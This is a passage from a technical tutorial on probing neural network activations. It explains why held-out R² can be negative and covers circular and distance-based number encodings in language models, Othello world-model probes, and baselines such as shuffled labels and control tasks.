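Suppose a probe for latitude makes errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Over the whole world, where latitudes might have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, its R² is 0.96. In a region where the standard deviation is only 4 degrees, the same errors give an R² of −0.56, because the variance in the denominator is much smaller. If the probe also places the whole region 10 degrees too far south, R² falls to −6.8. R² alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it helps to also report the error in degrees and the average error.

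Addition has the same problem. A probe trained on sums below 100 and tested on sums between 100 and 110 has to extrapolate. Its score depends on both the size of its errors and the narrow range of the test set.

### A test mean that differs from the training mean

The simplest kind of shift affects even a probe with no weights. If the probe always predicts the training mean and the score uses the test mean, then

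R² = −(training mean − test mean)² / (variance of the target in the test set)

Under a random split, the expected value is about −(1/n_train + 1/n_test), which is usually tiny but can account for the whole score. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) fitted ridge probes to three language models trained on protein sequences. The targets measured how mutations at one to four positions of a protein jointly affect its fitness, and each probe used the part of the representation that depends jointly on the same positions. At layer 0, the average scores for two, three and four positions were −0.0015, −0.0009 and −0.0000.

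All three models had these same scores to four decimal places, which would be odd if the probes were using any information from the models. At layer 0 each amino acid's embedding is unaffected by the others, so the part that depends jointly on several positions should be zero. The probes can then only predict a constant. With 7,352 training and 613 test examples, predicting the training mean should score about −0.002, which fits the results. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues rightly add that a score near zero doesn't rule out a nonlinear dependence.

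Leave-one-out cross-validation creates a mean shift by design. If the mean of N targets is μ, then the mean of the others after removing target yⱼ is

μ₋ⱼ = (Nμ − yⱼ) / (N − 1)

Removing a high or low target shifts the mean of the rest away from it. With N targets, a probe that predicts the mean of the rest therefore misses each target by N/(N − 1) times the target's distance from the overall mean μ. Its score against μ is 1 − (N/(N − 1))², or roughly −2/N.

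Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the consequences on random data, where there is nothing to learn. Ridge regression had a median R² of −0.016. Logistic regression was affected much more, with an average AUC of 0.23 when chance is 0.5. AUC depends only on how the predictions rank the examples, so even a tiny shift in the wrong direction can reverse the order. They corrected this by removing one more training example each time, chosen to bring the training mean back towards its usual value. This restored the AUC to 0.5 and moved the median R² to −0.009.

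The bias can also distort the choice of penalty. Strong penalties keep predictions close to the training mean, so the shift lowers their scores most, and leave-one-out tends to select weaker ones. The effect shrinks as the dataset grows. For the roughly 40,000 places in Barenholtz's data, where the penalty was chosen by leave-one-out, −2/N is −0.00005.

When cross-validation uses larger folds, one can either pool the squared errors of all folds before computing R² or compute one R² per fold and average them. Hawinkel and colleagues call these pooling and averaging. The targets in a small fold may happen to lie close together, which makes the denominator tiny and the fold's score hugely negative, and one such fold can dominate the average. If all targets in a fold are equal, R² is not finite, and scikit-learn by default replaces it with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for any others. Pooling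 avoids both problems.

### A badly chosen penalty

A small λ barely changes the chance weights. With 768 independent, standardised Gaussian coordinates, 1,000 examples and an unrelated target, the expected R² is about −3.3 without a penalty, −2.5 at λ = 10, −0.95 at λ = 100, −0.15 at λ = 1,000 and −0.006 at λ = 10,000. Even a penalty that seems large may do very little, so a grid of λ values that stops at 10 would leave the score far below zero.

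If λ is too large, the weights shrink towards zero and the prediction approaches the training mean. When the training and test sets come from the same distribution, the score then moves towards zero whatever the layer contains, but doesn't fall far below it. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) plots the effects of both small and large penalties for data on superconductors (810 training examples) and glassy materials (600). At very small penalties, the training score is slightly higher than the test score. Performance starts to decline when λ/n exceeds about 0.1, which is a λ of about 81 for 810 examples.

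In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) used linear probes to compare world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, on a simulated running cheetah. In a pilot, unpenalised probes on the 768-dimensional activations of one model had strongly negative R² for some observed quantities. Vakalis therefore standardised the activations, chose λ by a grid search on held-out data, and reported R² separately for each quantity. In a later comparison of two other world models, seven quantities had an R² of at least 0.7 in both.

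The sample size may explain the pilot's score. The later comparison used 1,552 states, half of them for fitting. If the pilot used a similar number, an unpenalised probe would have fitted 768 weights to about 776 examples, which is almost exactly the number that gives the worst expected score. For an unrelated target, that score would be around −110.

Tuning the ridge penalty λ largely removes this problem. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof that the peak in the error near n = d disappears with the best penalty. But the best penalty depends on the layer and the target as well as on n. Gao and colleagues say that probes of language models typically have many coordinates and few examples, and they choose λ separately for each combination of model, layer and concept. The validation examples must also resemble the test examples, because a λ chosen on a random split may be far too small for a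 test on an unfamiliar group.

### The exclusive-or example

Exclusive-or returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer's activation consists of just the two inputs x₁ and x₂, and the target is their exclusive-or. If the four possible input pairs are equally common, the target is uncorrelated with both inputs, so the best linear probe always predicts ½ and scores 0.

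Now we leave out each pair in turn and fit an unpenalised probe to the other three. The probe has two weights and a constant, so it fits those three perfectly.

| Pair left out | Target | Probe fitted to the other three | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | x₁ − x₂ | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | x₂ − x₁ | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

Each of the four predictions misses by 2, so the squared errors add up to 16. The squared distances of the targets from their mean of ½ add up to 1. The score is therefore 1 − 16/1, or −15.

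A penalty raises the score but never to zero. With λ = 1 the score is −3. With an infinite penalty the probe predicts the mean of the three training targets, which is ⅔ when the missing target is 0 and ⅓ when it is 1. Every prediction then misses by ⅔, and R² is 1 − 16/9, or −0.78. This score is below zero because leaving out a target shifts the training mean away from it. If the baseline is instead the training mean of each fit, the infinitely penalised probe scores 0 and the unpenalised one −8.

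The nonlinearity explains only why no linear probe can do better than predicting the mean. The score falls below zero because the missing pair always breaks the pattern of the other three. With a thousand slightly noisy copies of each pair and a random split, all four pairs would appear in the training set and the score would be close to zero. Keeping all copies of a pair on the same side of the split would bring back scores near −15. This matters for small networks with few possible inputs, where holding out input combinations may look like the more rigorous test.

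In *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, Kowalczyk and Chapelle study classification data on which most learning algorithms do well on the training examples but systematically worse than chance on the test examples. They call this anti-learning and distinguish it from overfitting because it is a property of the dataset.

### Finding the cause

Four checks usually separate these explanations. None of them requires running the network again, since the researcher already has the activations.

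1. Compute R² on the training set. For ridge or least squares with an unpenalised constant it cannot be negative, by the same argument as in the proof, because the fitting could always have chosen w = 0. A negative training score therefore points to an error in the code, such as a missing constant or targets in the wrong order. A high training score beside a negative test score is what noise produces: with 768 coordinates and 1,000 examples, an unrelated Gaussian target has an expected training score of 0.77. But the exclusive-or probe also fits its training data perfectly, so this check cannot rule out a systematic difference between the two sets.

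2. Plot the test score against λ, from almost no penalty to one so large that the probe predicts only the training mean. If the score at the largest λ is still clearly negative, the means of the two sets differ. If the curve rises from far below zero to about zero and stays there, noise caused the negative score and the probe has found no usable linear signal. If the curve becomes clearly positive somewhere in between, the original λ was a poor choice. This plot is for diagnosis only, and the reported λ still has to come from the validation set.

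3. Refit the probe on increasing numbers of training examples. Noise fades roughly as d/n once n is well above d, so an unpenalised score of −0.62 at 2,000 examples should be close to −0.08 at 10,000. If the curve levels off below zero, more data of the same kind will not help. The smallest sample should be well above d, because below it the score can fall as n grows.

4. Compare a random split with a grouped one. A score near or above zero on the random split and below zero on the grouped split means that the probe fails to carry over to new groups. If both are equally negative, noise or a poor λ is more likely. The random split alone answers a narrower question. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found average scores between 0.82 and 0.99 in the later layers of their protein models, and note that their random split does not show whether the probes would work for unfamiliar mutations.

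A score only slightly below zero may be due to chance and need no further explanation. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error for held-out R², which a researcher can use to judge whether a score such as −0.01 differs from zero.

### Reporting negative scores

Some researchers clip negative scores to zero. There is an argument for this if the aim is to estimate how well the best linear probe would do on the same distribution. That value is never negative, so zero is always closer to it than a negative estimate is. But clipping can bias averages upward. If half of a set of unrelated targets score −0.02 and the other half 0.02, the average is zero before clipping and 0.01 after. Clipping also hides the difference between −0.001, which is harmless, and −3.3, which shows that the fit failed and that the neighbouring layers may also need another look.

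Averaging over targets can hide a failed fit even without clipping. By default, scikit-learn's function returns the unweighted average of the targets' scores, so nine targets at 0.9 and one at −3 average 0.51. Vakalis avoids this by scoring each quantity separately.

Zhou and colleagues state that they report ordinary, unclipped R². Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, plot the negative scores of control positions in a transformer that extracts digits. Where they clip a derived measure of improvement over the untrained network, they also give the range of the raw differences, from −0.08 to 0.75. When one very negative value would flatten the rest of a plot, truncating the axis and printing the value beside it keeps the curve readable without changing the data.

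## Quantities that are encoded but not along a straight line

A layer's activations can determine a quantity exactly even when the best linear probe for it scores zero, as in the network that multiplies two signs. In related cases, trained networks encode a quantity as an angle or a distance. Sometimes a linear probe fails only because the researcher has described the target differently from how the network represents it.

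### A number on a circle

Suppose a layer stores a whole number x from 0 to N−1 as two coordinates:

C = cos(2πkx/N),  S = sin(2πkx/N)

The whole number k is how many times the points go round the circle as x runs through its N values. With N = 10 and k = 1, the ten digits lie 36° apart. If k and N have no common factor greater than 1, all N points are different, so the activations determine x.

To find out how well a linear probe can predict x, assume that all values of x are equally common and that 2k is not a multiple of N. Then C and S both have mean zero and variance ½, and they are uncorrelated. The formula for the best linear probe from the last section becomes

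R² = 2 × (Cov(x, C)² + Cov(x, S)²) / Var(x)

Both covariances follow from one sum. Let z be the complex number exp(2πik/N), so that zˣ has real part C and imaginary part S. Multiplying Σ x zˣ by (z − 1) cancels almost everything and leaves N, because zᴺ = 1. Therefore

Σ x zˣ = N / (z − 1)

The average of x zˣ is 1/(z − 1), and its real and imaginary parts are the two covariances. The squared length of z − 1 is 4 sin²(πk/N), so the squared covariances add up to 1/(4 sin²(πk/N)). The variance of x is (N² − 1)/12. Putting these together gives

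R² = 6 / ((N² − 1) × sin²(πk/N))

For N = 10 and k = 1 this is 0.63. The small digits are on one side of the circle and the large ones on the other, so a straight line across the circle captures a rough trend. For N = 12 and k = 5 it is 0.045, because consecutive numbers are 150° apart, which leaves hardly any trend.

Even the score of 0.63 overstates how well the probe recovers the digit. For the ten digits, the best linear prediction is 4.5 − C − 3.08 × S. It predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4, about 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9. After rounding, every digit is wrong except possibly 4 and 5, whose predictions could round either way.

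A linear probe for C and another for S both reach an R² of 1. Their two predictions give a point on the circle, and the arctangent gives its angle. For k = 1, dividing the angle by 360°/N gives x. For N = 12 and k = 5, the same division gives m, the remainder when 5x is divided by 12, and x is the remainder when 5m is divided by 12. For example, the number 7 lies at 330°, so m is 11 and 5m is 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. The trained part of this procedure is still linear, since the arctangent has no weights to fit. With ten digits, the procedure still gives the right digit when the angle is off by less than 18°.

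A linear classifier can also recover x from the circle by giving each candidate j the score C × cos(2πkj/N) + S × sin(2πkj/N), which equals cos(2πk(x − j)/N) and is highest when j = x. A ten-class logistic probe could therefore identify every digit from the same activations that give a regression probe an R² of 0.63. Whether a linear probe fails here depends on whether it is trained to predict the digit as a quantity or as a label.

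A layer may also contain several circles with different values of k. Their coordinates are uncorrelated, so their contributions to R² add up. For the ten digits they are:

| k | Digits per turn | R² for the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 3⅓ | 0.093 |
| 4 | 2½ | 0.067 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.030 |

For k = 5 the sine is always zero, which halves the value from the formula. The five values add up to 1, so a linear probe with access to all five circles can predict the digit perfectly. A rising R² might mean only that a layer has added another circle, when the activations already determined the digit.

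### Digits in language models

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that added slightly noisy values would more often be off by 1 or 2, so they suspected that Llama represents each digit separately.

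To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the whole numbers up to 2,000 and collected the last token's activation at every layer. For each digit, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the digit's point on a circle, using 1,800 of the numbers. They converted the predicted angles for the other 200 back into digits and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, accuracy was 91% for Llama and 92% for Mistral. When they instead represented each number as one of 2,000 points on a single circle, accuracy was below 1%.

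That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring points on the large circle are only 0.18° apart. An error of a tenth of a degree gives the wrong number, whereas a digit is still read correctly with an error of up to 18°. The other bases tested are a fairer control. Bases 9 and 11 allow almost the same error as base 10, but accuracy outside base 10 was typically no higher than 0.2. The models' tokens don't fully explain the higher accuracy in base 10 either, because Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral has one per digit.

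Levy and Geva then changed digits inside Llama. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they negated one digit's two circle coordinates at layer 3. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 to it and drops any carry. Changing the tens digit, for example, should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, whereas replacing the number's token with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time. About half of the answers were at least close, for instance with the changed digit off by one.

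The model therefore makes some use of the circles. But for the hundreds digit, "close" is a weak standard, because a random number would be within 100 of the intended one up to a fifth of the time. Levy and Geva also had to enlarge the reversed components by a factor of 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information leaves the token before layer 3.

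### High correlation without exact recovery

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They trained ridge probes on two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B to predict the base-2 logarithm of the numbers in 9,000 addition problems, where the numbers had two to ten digits. At every layer, correlation and R² were high, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number.

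Both can be true because the numbers span a wide range. With equally many numbers of each length, their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 8.6. At an R² of 0.999, the typical error in the logarithm is 0.27, so the predicted number is off by a factor of about 1.2. For a typical error of 1% in the number itself, R² would have to be about 0.999997. A probe that used only the number of digits would score 0.99. Zhu and colleagues saw something like this in the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, where the predictions for numbers of the same length formed horizontal bands.

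Zhu and colleagues also tried a neural probe with 256 hidden units. It did no better than the linear one, which they took as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so. But Levy and Geva recovered exact digits from Mistral 7B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues had studied, by fitting linear maps onto circles. Levy and Geva used numbers up to 2,000, which are much easier than the ten-digit numbers in the earlier study. Still, a small neural probe that does no better than a linear one is weak evidence that a layer contains nothing more precise, because training may not have found the right function.

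One intervention by Zhu and colleagues fits the digit account better than it fits the claim in their paper's title. Mistral-7B splits numbers into one token per digit, and the probes could read the whole number from the activation at its last token. In a problem with 5678, they replaced the activation at the last digit with the corresponding activation from a problem with 9999. The model then answered as though the number were 5679.

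### Sine waves in newer models

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the input embeddings, the vectors a model starts with, for the tokens 0 to 999. Each number has only one such vector, so a probe must generalise to numbers it wasn't trained on. Their linear classifier represents each candidate number by sines and cosines of many frequencies. It recovered nearly every number in most of the models, whereas earlier regression probes had been inaccurate. In control tests on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, its accuracy was zero. The exception among the models was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely show the wave pattern although it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition evidently doesn't require this pattern in the embeddings.

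*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) extended the method to all layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences. Accuracy on unseen numbers was above 90% in most cases, and the weak results were mainly in the first and last layers. The paper also shows how much the choice of method can affect what is recovered from an activation. For long numbers that span several tokens, the paper's probe recovered the preceding token from the last token's activation 99% of the time. TunedLens, a general-purpose method that uses a learned linear map to turn an activation into a token prediction, did so only about 50% of the time.

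Štefánik and colleagues tested the same probe on days and months, leaving out one item at a time. In every model, it recovered six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months. It always missed the first item on the list, Monday or January, and when they reversed the list, it missed Sunday or December instead. The failure therefore comes from the probe, which seems to miss whichever item is numbered zero.

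Two more papers find evidence that models encode magnitude. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports an R² above 0.998 for the logarithm of numbers in Mistral-7B, across decimal and scientific notation, but attributes the close fit to overfitting to very specific prompt formats. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares how similar the activations of different numbers are. Logarithmic magnitude explained 55–63% of the variation in similarity, and the number of digits explained 8–15%. This is compatible with the digit circles, because the number of digits differs from their values, and an exact code may account for little of the variation. The models probably hold both a rough magnitude and exact digits.

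Number embeddings can have a clear periodic pattern even when a linear probe can't read a digit from them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text step by step, on the same data. Both networks' number embeddings had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger. The researchers then fitted linear classifiers for the last digit and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The classifiers scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings but were at chance on the LSTM's.

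A peak at period 10 only requires the average embeddings of numbers with different last digits to differ. Classifying a single number by its last digit also requires those averages to be far apart compared with the spread among numbers that share a last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that the peak is necessary for linear classification but not sufficient, however large it is. Even the frequencies of numbers in the training text, with no network involved, have peaks at the same periods.

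### Months, weekdays and base 10

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes circles for weekdays and months in the activations of several language models. GPT-2 has these circles but does no better than a trivial baseline on questions such as "Two days from Monday is", so finding a circle does not show that a model answers by moving two steps round it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It doesn't go round the circle either. They looked for parts of the activation they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. At the last token, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately until just before the MLP of layer 18. After this MLP, they could swap the answer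 instead.

They also trained linear probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on ordinary addition problems. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base 10 rather than a 12-month cycle. As a direct test, they moved the relevant part of the activation from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and never answered with a month.

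Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle of answer months at the last token before layers 22 to 25. A researcher who probed only for that circle would have placed the calculation at least four layers too late.

The exact angle on such a circle may also carry less information than it appears to. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily round the weekday circle. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, but mentioning a time of day shifted the angle by at most 6.3°. An irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. A circular probe can identify the day, but an angle between Monday and Tuesday is poor evidence that the model represents Monday evening.

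### Distance from a centre

Suppose a layer stores a quantity r as the distance of the point (h₁, h₂) from the origin, and the direction of the point varies evenly and independently of r. For every example at (h₁, h₂) there is an equally likely one at (−h₁, −h₂) with the same r. Both covariances are therefore zero, and so is the best linear R². Recoding the target doesn't help, because the same argument applies to r², log r or any other function of r. But

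r² = h₁² + h₂²

so a linear probe that also receives the squares of the coordinates can predict r² exactly. If the centre lies somewhere else, expanding the squared distance only adds terms in h₁ and h₂ and a constant, which the probe already has.

In 2026 BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about a small text classifier with such a feature. The classifier predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a sentence. Linear probes on one layer of 64 numbers predicted seven of these properties almost perfectly, but the probe for whether the sentence mentions a country had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. A small neural probe for the same property reached 0.99.

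Solvers found that activations for sentences that mention a country lie near the centre of a plane in the layer's activation space, while those for other sentences lie farther out. One solver showed that a single direction is nearly enough to detect mentions of both food and countries. The sign of the activation's component along that direction indicates whether the sentence mentions food, and the component's size indicates whether it mentions a country. The square of the component alone detected country mentions with an AUC of 0.98.

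Another solver checked that the network uses the distance. Moving the activations of sentences that don't mention a country towards the centre flipped the network's answer 82% of the time, and moving those of sentences that do mention one away from the centre flipped it 99% of the time. The solver also found that a linear probe could still read the feature just before the layer's nonlinear step, which sets negative numbers to zero. That step removed the linear copy and left only the distance, which the next layer turned back into a linear signal. A linear probe's accuracy would therefore fall to chance and rise again across the layers, although the activations determined the answer throughout.

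### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and discs change colour when the opponent encloses them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

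The error of the linear probes never fell below 20%, while a neural probe with one hidden layer reached 1.7%. Li and colleagues also ran both kinds of probe on a network with random weights, where both had errors above 25%. The neural probe's low error on the trained network therefore can't be explained just by any traces of the moves that a random network preserves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

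In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from whether a disc is black or white to whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello network and found almost the same accuracies, about 75% and 99.5%.

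The recoding works because colour is a product. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. With black as +1 and white as −1,

colour = m × t

Even if a layer contains both m and t, a linear probe for their product can do no better than chance, as in the multiplying network. The score of about 75% fits this explanation, because roughly 53% of squares are empty, and a probe that identified the empty squares and classified the others at chance would be right about 76% of the time. The colours are of little use to the network, since the rules are the same for both players.

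Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They give the example of a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the network needs to apply Newton's law.

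They also showed that the simpler description is enough to control the network. They edited the activations to change one disc and counted errors in the predicted set of legal moves for the altered board. The average was 2.7 errors without an edit, 0.12 after editing through the neural probe for colours, and 0.10 after adding the linear direction for own or opponent.

### Choosing a remedy

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can recode the target, give the probe squares and products of the activations, or use a more flexible probe. The best choice depends on the encoding:

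| Method | Digit on a circle, k = 1 | Distance from a centre | Product of two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | R² = 0.63 | R² = 0 | R² = 0 |
| Recoded target | exact, from cosine and sine | R² = 0 | exact, from the separate signs |
| Squares and products added | R² = 0.81 | exact for r² | exact |
| Flexible probe with enough data | close to exact | close to exact | close to exact |

Squares help only partly with the circle because they double the angle. For example, C² = ½ + ½ cos(4πkx/N), so the probe also gets the circle with k = 2, which raises R² from 0.63 to 0.81. Predicting the digit perfectly would take products of up to five coordinates.

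The number of products also grows quickly with the size of the layer. A layer with 64 coordinates has 2,080 squares and pairwise products, and one with 4,096 has about 8.4 million. Reducing the activations to a few principal components first makes the number smaller, but can lose low-variance signals.

A kernel probe avoids writing out the products. It predicts a new example from its similarity to the training examples:

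ŷ(h) = Σ αᵢ K(h, hᵢ)

Here K measures similarity. For ridge regression without a constant, the weights are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is now the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples. Choosing K(h, h′) = (1 + h · h′)² gives the probe all squares and pairwise products, and a Gaussian function of the distance between h and h′ allows much more complicated shapes. The matrix has one row and one column per training example, so this method is practical for thousands of examples but hardly for millions. A small neural probe is more practical for large datasets, but training it is not guaranteed to find the best solution, as the comparison of Zhu and colleagues with Levy and Geva suggests.

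### What a stronger probe costs

A flexible probe may do the calculation itself. In the four-layer network that multiplies two signs, a probe with pairwise products already scores 1 after layer 2, although the network only multiplies them in layer 3. The curve therefore rises one layer too early, as it does for a linear probe and a sum. In a transformer, the activations at every layer determine the prompt, so with enough data and a flexible enough probe, the curve could be high at every layer and give no information about where the network computes anything.

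In the Othello experiments, the neural probe read disc colours with high accuracy from a network that, as far as the experiments show, represents each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. That accuracy was good evidence that the activations contain the board in some form, but not that any layer computed which discs were black.

Recoding the target doesn't make the probe any stronger, because each fitted output is still a weighted sum, but it does give the researcher more choices. Someone who tries twenty recodings and reports the best needs separate data to validate that choice. The apparent location can also change layers depending on the recoding, as it does for the months in Llama.

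It therefore makes sense to fit a linear probe and a small neural probe to the same activations, with the same data split. If the neural probe does much better, it is worth looking for a simpler description of the target before relying on that probe's curve. In Othello, the simpler description was to label pieces as own or opponent instead of black or white. In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, the linear probe for own and opponent did slightly better than the neural probe for black and white, which reached 98.7%.

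## Baselines that a probe score has to beat

Even if a linear probe predicts the owner of an Othello disc with 99% accuracy, that score is evidence about the network only if the probe would do worse without what the researcher wants to credit, such as the network's training or the computation in its later layers. Researchers use several baselines to check this. Each baseline should use the same examples, data split and kind of probe as the real activations, with the regularization penalty tuned separately.

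### Shuffled labels

A flexible enough fitting procedure can produce a respectable score from noise. To measure how high a score chance alone can give, researchers shuffle the targets among the examples and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and layer. If the real score is the best of 32 layers, each shuffled score must also be the best of 32. If the real score is higher than all of 99 shuffled scores, the p-value is 1/100.

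Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed several language models for the coordinates and populations of cities and countries. They shuffled the targets ten times, averaged the resulting errors, and reported the "probe error reduction":

1 − (error on the real targets) / (average error on shuffled targets)

Error reduction looks like R², but it compares the probe with one fitted to shuffled targets, which usually does worse than predicting the mean. For an unpenalised probe with 768 coordinates and 1,000 examples, the error on shuffled targets is about 4.3 times the target's variance, so a probe with an R² of −1 on the real targets would have an error reduction of 0.54. A similar effect appears in Liétard and colleagues' results for the populations of countries, where the linear probe on GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models and also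 the largest error reduction, because its error on shuffled targets was high too. Reporting the real and shuffled scores side by side is safer.

Shuffling the targets can also miss leakage. If the training and test sets contain near-copies with the same target, a probe can score well by memorizing them. Shuffling targets example by example gives the copies different targets, which removes this advantage from the baseline. Giving each group of copies one random target keeps the advantage, so a leaky split produces a suspiciously high shuffled score.

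### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe for parts of speech reads grammatical information from the activations or merely identifies each word and memorises its usual tag. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

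They tested this on ELMo, an older language model with two LSTM layers. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising.

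Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the control task to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real task stayed at 97.2%. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help with parts of speech. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

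The two layers of ELMo rank differently on accuracy and selectivity. The table gives the linear probe's results, along with those for an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Representation | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

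Probe accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, while selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity to predict its tag, and that this identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, the second layer's lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that grammatical information was lost there. But its higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better either, because selectivity is higher only due to lower accuracy on the control task.

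A control task for addition could assign every number a random value and train the probe to predict the sum of the values assigned to a and b. In the four-layer adder, a probe after layer 2 would fail this task, because no weighted sum of a and b reproduces those random sums. High selectivity is therefore evidence against memorising, but this probe still does the real addition itself.

### Objections to control tasks

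Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks are not much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and assigns the most common label to new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is an important part of knowing a language.

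This objection is good if the aim is to estimate how much information about grammar the activations contain, but weaker if the aim is to compare layers. A lookup table works at any depth where a probe can identify the word, so its contribution to the score is little evidence of what the layers in between have done.

A different problem emerged when Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared ordinary probes with a method that learns a prefix to place before the text. The prefix is a list of trained vectors that prompts the frozen model to output the label itself. They ran all the methods on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

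| Method | Real task, trained | Control task, trained | Real task, random | Control task, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The learned prefix is the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained model but the best by the random-weights baseline, where it scores barely above the 12.6% achieved by always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell for every method when they randomised the model, so it must also depend on the activations.

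Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers arguably doesn't need that assumption, because it relies on word identity being easier to read from one layer than from another. But this interpretation changes what selectivity measures, since a layer can become more selective just by making words harder to recognise. Control accuracy is therefore a poor basis for ranking layers, though it is useful as a warning about a particular probe on a particular layer.

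### A control task for positions in a text

The same idea works for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models answer questions from 25 tasks step by step. They patched each activation from this reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation "recovering" if that run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels for new questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

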